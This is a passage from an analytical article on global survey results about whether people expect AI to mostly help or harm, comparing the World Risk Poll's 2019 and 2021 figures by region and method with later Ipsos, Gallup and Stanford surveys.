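Both documents print the AI question straight after one asking whether people would feel safe in a car without a human driver. Worldwide, 65% said no. If interviewers followed this order, most respondents had just expressed unease about one use of AI when they heard the question about AI in general. However, the first document includes only the four questions that the Foundation analysed in that report, and the second groups questions by theme. The methodology for the wave (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2022) covers the questionnaire's development and testing but not the order of the questions.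 Interviewers probably followed the printed order, but these sources don't confirm it.

### The world result in 2021

Interviewers spoke to 125,911 people in 121 countries. This time, the Foundation published most of the answer codes separately:

| Answer | World | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly help | 39% | 35% | 42% |
| Mostly harm | 28% | 29% | 27% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 2% |
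| Don't have opinion | 22% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't know or refused | 8% | 9% | 8% |

The breakdown helps explain the 2019 remainder. Neudert and colleagues' "neither" column covered about 16% of the world's adults, and it was unclear whether that included people who gave no opinion. In 2021, only 2% volunteered "neither". Such a large fall in two years would be very strange, so the 2019 column most likely did include people with no opinion. If so, few of the 29% had judged the help and harm to be equal.

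In the 119 countries that Gallup polled in both 2019 and 2021, "mostly help" went from 40% to 39% and "mostly harm" from 30% to 28%. Among people who chose one of these two answers, 57% chose "mostly help" in 2019 and 58% did in 2021. The Foundation calls the two years' results similar, which is fair for the world as a whole.

The 2021 results also support the calculation that the lead for "mostly help" comes from East Asia. Gallup couldn't ask about discrimination in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so Lloyd's Register Foundation left these countries out when it compared people who had and hadn't experienced discrimination. Those who had were evenly split, with 35% for each answer, and those who hadn't chose "mostly help" by 33% to 32%. With all countries included, "mostly help" led by 11 points, and China is by far the largest of the three that were left out.

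Religion made more difference than sex. Among people who said religion was important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 48% of everyone else. Some of this gap must reflect where people live, since few East Asians call religion important. But the gap also appears within the United States, where the figures were 25% and 43%.

### Changes in the regions

The regional results changed much more than the world total. In the table below, the 2019 figures are from Neudert and colleagues and the 2021 figures are from the Foundation. The Foundation divides Europe into three regions and Africa into four, so for those two continents the table gives the lowest and highest regional figures.

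| Region | Mostly help, 2019 and 2021 | Mostly harm, 2019 and 2021 | "Mostly help" among those who chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East Asia | 59%, 57% | 11%, 13% | 84%, 81% |
| South Asia | 31%, 31% | 33%, 36% | 48%, 46% |
| Southeast Asia | 37%, 33% | 25%, 27% | 60%, 55% |
| Central Asia | 36%, 33% | 34%, 28% | 51%, 54% |
| Middle East | 38%, 32% | 33%, 32% | 54%, 50% |
| North America | 41%, 33% | 47%, 34% | 47%, 49% |
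| Latin America and Caribbean | 26%, 30% | 49%, 34% | 35%, 47% |
| Europe | 38%, 38–48% | 43%, 27–35% | 47%, 56–64% |
| Africa | 41%, 22–30% | 31%, 33–51% | 57%, 30–45% |

North America and Latin America together have about 14% of the world's adults. The falls in "mostly harm" there would alone have lowered the world figure by about 2 points (0.053 × 13 + 0.086 × 15), and Europe's fall would have lowered it further. A rise in Africa offset part of this, while the figure changed less in most of Asia, where more than half of the world's adults live.

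Eastern Africa was the only region where a majority expected AI to mostly harm people, with 51% expecting harm and 22% expecting help. The share expecting harm was 62% in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda. In South Korea, 70% expected AI to mostly help, as did 67% in Finland and 62% in Japan, all above China's 56%. In 2019, people in low-income and high-income economies had been almost equally likely to answer "mostly help". By 2021, several of the poorest regions were among the most wary.

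### Why the regional figures changed

North America is the easiest region to compare because Gallup interviewed people in the same two countries, by telephone, both times. The fall in "mostly harm" from 47% to 34% therefore can't be due to a change in countries or interview method. It is also too large to be chance, given about 1,000 interviews in the United States in each wave.

Most of the change came from people who stopped choosing a side. The share choosing neither answer rose from about 12% to about 33%, while the balance among those who did choose barely moved. This pattern would appear if the invitation, now attached directly to the AI question, drew people away from both answers. Schuman and Presser's stronger filter similarly added 23 points to the share with no opinion. A real growth in uncertainty would produce the same pattern, but it seems less likely that a fifth of North Americans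 lost their opinion of AI in two years. Either way, the lower figure for harm is poor evidence that North Americans had become less worried.

In Latin America and the Caribbean, the balance did change. Among people who chose between help and harm, the share answering "mostly help" rose from 35% to 47%. But the interview method changed too. In 2021, Gallup interviewed people by telephone in eight of the region's 18 countries, including Brazil and Mexico, the two largest. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report Methodology* (2024), Gallup had returned to its pre-pandemic methods almost everywhere by 2023, and all interviews in the region were face to face again. The eight countries were therefore presumably among the 36 worldwide that switched from home visits to telephone calls between the first two waves.

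Telephone surveys miss people without telephones, who are less likely to be online. In 2021, only 28% of people without internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 44% of those with access. Gallup's weighting corrects for some of this. Anyone with the full dataset could check how much the switch to telephones mattered by looking at the ten countries in the region where interviewers still visited homes. If opinion moved as much there, the switch doesn't explain the change. China also went from home visits to mobile phones, and its figures moved by only 3 or 4 points, so a switch doesn't always produce a large change.

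Telephone interviewing can't explain the high figure in Eastern Africa, because Gallup interviewed people at home in six of the seven countries it polled there, all except Mauritius. The mix of countries may have contributed, since Gallup polled 12 in the region in 2023 and the seven from 2021 may not represent it well. The new wording is a weaker explanation, because if it frightened people in Kenya, it should have had some effect in Spain too, unless the translations gave it a very different meaning. Worry about AI may really have grown in Africa, but the published figures aren't enough to establish this.

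Lloyd's Register Foundation confirms that the countries and interview method changed, and it compares world results using only the countries included in both polls. It does not report any test of the new wording against the old.

### The later waves

The AI question was probably not part of the 2023 wave, and it was not in the 2025 questionnaire. The Foundation's list of questions includes it under 2019 and 2021 only, so a note in the 2019 section suggesting that interviewers also asked it in 2023 looks like a mistake. The Foundation's methodology for the 2023 wave lists the resilience questions among those it kept and does not mention AI. The 2021 figures therefore appear to be the last ones.

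The Foundation may have expected opinion to change slowly. On a web page called *The next Poll*, it asked for suggestions on which questions to discontinue, and which to skip for one wave and bring back in 2025 because the answers would change slowly. It planned to finalise the 2023 questionnaire between June and December 2022, and ChatGPT was released near the end of that period. The questions added in 2025 were mainly about climate change and disasters.

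If the poll asked the question again now, the results still could not be compared cleanly with the earlier ones. Lloyd's Register Foundation explains that Gallup has used a web survey in China since 2023, with respondents from commercial panels that people choose to join. A change in the Chinese figures could come from the new kind of sample, and China has enough weight to move the world result.

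### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Opinion has probably shifted since 2021. The polling company Ipsos has asked about AI every year since 2022. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, describes a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when ChatGPT arrived, and little change afterwards. Excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, and the same people often feel both.

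While preparing its 2026 World Poll, Gallup tested and then dropped a question similar to the World Risk Poll's. It tried out draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* quotes one draft as "does AI make you feel more hopeful or more worried?" Participants resisted choosing between the two. A woman in India called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British participant was less worried for themselves than for people early in their careers. The final survey uses separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry, so people can report several at once.

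The World Risk Poll question avoids some of these problems. Someone who is 70% hopeful can reasonably answer "mostly help", and the wording specifies which people it is asking about and over what period. But the question has no good answer for someone who is evenly torn.

Gallup's 2026 questions also describe AI differently. In the test interviews, people usually took AI to mean chatbots, and a definition based on "human thinking" confused them. Gallup therefore named specific tools and common uses, such as writing text and making images, and decided to skip the attitude questions for people who had never heard of AI. In 2019 and 2021, interviewers asked everyone about AI and referred to machines and robots. Respondents could easily have been thinking of factory robots then and chatbots in 2026.

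In September 2026, Gallup published results for 37 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighed concern across these countries, although worry was high in Western ones. In 34 of the 37, more adults felt positive about AI than negative, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Gault (2026) writes in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

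None of this shows whether the 41% for "mostly help" has risen or fallen. A count of countries doesn't account for their populations, and people can worry about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm over 20 years.

Another recent survey measured policy preferences. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025. It found that 58% preferred "fostering advancements in science through AI innovation", while 41% preferred using regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Someone could expect AI to harm their country and still choose the first option. The two answers also account for 99% of respondents, whereas 29% chose neither side in the 2019 World Risk Poll. The online survey also left out people without internet access, who were less hopeful about AI in 2021.

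The closest recent measure to "mostly help" may be in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. In 2025, 59% of people saw "more benefits than drawbacks" in AI products and services, up from 55% the year before, and 52% said such products made them nervous. This measure is about products, though, and a person can find a translation app useful without expecting AI to be good for the country over 20 years.

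People are more pessimistic about AI when the question is about work. A Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries found pessimism about its effects on both jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).
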